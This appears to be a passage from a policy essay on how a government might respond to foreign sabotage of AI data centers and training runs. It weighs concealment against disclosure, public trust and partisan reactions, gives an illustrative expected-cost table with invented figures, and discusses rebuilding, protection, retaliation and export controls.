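A government that could not hide the damage from sabotage might still hide its cause. The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026) counts at least eight American systems that failed between November 12 and 17, 2026. Microsoft's office software went down partly because of a bug that had gone unnoticed since July, and aviation officials halted flights nationwide after a flood of network traffic destabilized old equipment. People who live through such a week have good reason to believe an official explanation that blames a technical fault.

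Training runs also break down often without sabotage. While training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed most of them to faulty hardware. A saboteur who caused a few more might fool the engineers, as the makers of Stuxnet did at Natanz. The company would then blame its own staff or suppliers, and the government would not know of any foreign attack to conceal. A burning building, or the same malicious code in three laboratories, would be much harder to explain as a routine failure.

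The company and the government might want to give different explanations for a setback. A chief executive facing angry investors could prefer to blame a hostile foreign power rather than the company's own engineers, as DeepSeek may have preferred to blame an attack rather than overloaded servers. A president who hoped to avoid a confrontation would rather blame the engineers. In the United States the company could speak publicly before the government did, so a quiet response might require its cooperation.

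Many Americans might also not believe official reassurance. Only 31 percent trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure in any country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The question was about regulation, not honesty after an attack, but the result still gives a president who says "it was a software bug" little reason to expect to be believed, particularly after years of official warnings about Chinese competition.

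### Would voters see a company's loss as their own?

Whether the public sees sabotage as a national loss probably depends on what the saboteur hit. A fire at a national laboratory working on the Genesis Mission would be a loss to the public, which owns the laboratory. Damage to an AWS site in Bahrain was hardly a national loss to most Americans, even though the U.S. military ran some of its computing on the company's cloud.

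A training center in Texas or Virginia falls somewhere in between. Staff deaths would immediately make the sabotage a national matter, whoever owned the building. If only equipment were destroyed, some voters would think of the country's position against China, while others would see a rich company with insurance and a backup. Politicians would push people toward one view or the other. Republicans currently care more about American leadership in AI, so a Democratic president who said little would be easy for them to criticize. A Republican president who did the same might disappoint more of his own supporters, but they would also be more willing to believe his explanation.

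Executives who tell Congress that the nation's future depends on their data centers cannot easily call the loss of one a private matter. But Amazon's silence about its military customers suggests that a company may play down its national importance when that importance makes it a target.

### A worked example

The table below applies the earlier formula for the expected cost of silence. In each row, the fourth number is the product of the first three. The numbers are invented, and no poll or experiment has measured any of them for an AI project.

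| Imaginary case | Public learns | Blames a foreign state | Support lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI project | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 points | 3.0 points |
| Project presented as a source of national pride | 0.8 | 0.7 | 14 points | 7.8 points |
| The same proud project, with successful concealment | 0.2 | 0.7 | 14 points | 2.0 points |

The second row assumes that pride raises all three terms. A celebrated project attracts more reporters and has deadlines that everyone knows, so damage is more likely to become public. People who have heard for years about a race with a rival will suspect that rival sooner, and they will mind more if their leader does nothing.

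In this example, the publicity around a project that inspires national pride adds more to the leader's expected loss than the pride itself. If pride raised only the support at stake, from 10 points to 14, the expected loss would rise from 3 points to 4.2. Raising the chance of foreign blame to 0.7 as well would bring it to 4.9. The rest of the increase, to 7.8, comes from the greater chance that the public learns of the damage.

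In the third row, people are as proud and as suspicious as in the second. The expected loss is a quarter as large only because the chance of discovery falls from 0.8 to 0.2. With these numbers, silence about the project people are proud of has a smaller expected loss than silence about the ordinary one, as long as the government can keep the chance of discovery below about 31 percent.

The table leaves out the anger that a failed cover-up would cause. Suppose voters who discover one punish the leader by extra points for the deceit, regardless of whom they blame for the damage. If only one cover-up in five fails, that penalty would have to exceed 29 points to make concealment worse than the open silence in the second row. If half fail, 6 points would be enough. A leader therefore needs to know how well the government can keep secrets, and officials may well overestimate that ability.

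The 14-point figure is the least certain. The modest effects in Schulman's experiments suggest that the difference between an ordinary project and one that inspires national pride may be smaller than 4 points. But a real attack on a celebrated project might anger people far more than a broken promise of new spending.

### Democracies and states that control the press

Censorship mainly reduces the chance that people learn of the damage. The UAE could arrest people who filmed drone strikes, and the Soviet Union hid its moon rocket for two decades. A government that censors can also order a company to keep quiet, while an American president has to persuade it to.

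A government cannot censor its attacker, though. The Revolutionary Guards announced their strikes regardless of what Bahrain and Dubai chose to say. Secret sabotage is easier to hide because the saboteur usually wants to avoid exposure too. If China or the United States damaged one of the other's laboratories, both governments might want silence. American journalists would not want to keep quiet about an attack on an American laboratory, but Chinese editors would probably have to keep quiet about one in China.

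Press control also changes the other two terms, but less predictably. Officials can tell newspapers to report a power fault, and many readers will believe it. They can also let newspapers accuse a foreign country while diplomats say nothing, as happened after the attack on DeepSeek. But people who know their news is censored may suspect the worst when a famous laboratory stops announcing results.

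Leaders in a democracy have less control over what people know and more need to explain themselves, but this can also help them. They can admit the attack, brief opposition leaders privately, and argue that restraint serves the country. American survey respondents have accepted that argument even from leaders they disliked. Leaders are most vulnerable in the first days, when a rival politician can demand an answer on television before investigators know whether there was an attack.

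### Building faster or striking back

A leader who needs to do something visible could promise to rebuild the damaged project on a larger scale. Kennedy and Rouhani both chose more ambitious goals after setbacks. In AI, much of the money is already available because companies plan to spend it anyway. Building also requires no proof of who was responsible, so a president could announce a bigger data center and better security without mentioning sabotage.

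Responding to sabotage with faster construction has two weaknesses. First, most Americans do not want an AI data center near them, and some would be asked to accept higher electricity bills in the name of national pride. Second, it would speed up the project that the saboteur wanted to slow, and under the arrangement that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, a larger and faster project would justify another attack. Iran's decision to enrich uranium to 60 percent in response to the Natanz blackout had the same drawback.

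Spending on protection is less provocative. Data centers have fences, cameras and guards, but these are no use against drones. Kahn cites Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who said that disabling some cooling units can take a center offline without hitting the computers. Stronger defenses, spare parts and off-site copies of important work would reduce the damage from a second attack and give a leader something to show voters.

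Retaliation would satisfy people who want the attacker to suffer, but it is riskier. Zelensky could retaliate openly because Ukraine was already at war and many Ukrainians had lived under Russian attack for years. In peacetime, a strike on a foreign data center could start a series of attacks on targets that are large, expensive and impossible to move. The United States has more big data centers than any other country, so it would have a lot to lose.

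Economic measures fall between building and striking back. An American president could respond to Chinese sabotage by tightening the existing controls on advanced chips, which most voters in ARI's 2025 poll supported, and give ordinary security reasons. Chinese officials who knew about the sabotage would understand that this was a response to it. American voters who had never heard of it would see only another step in a familiar dispute, and those who had heard rumors could take it as the response they wanted.
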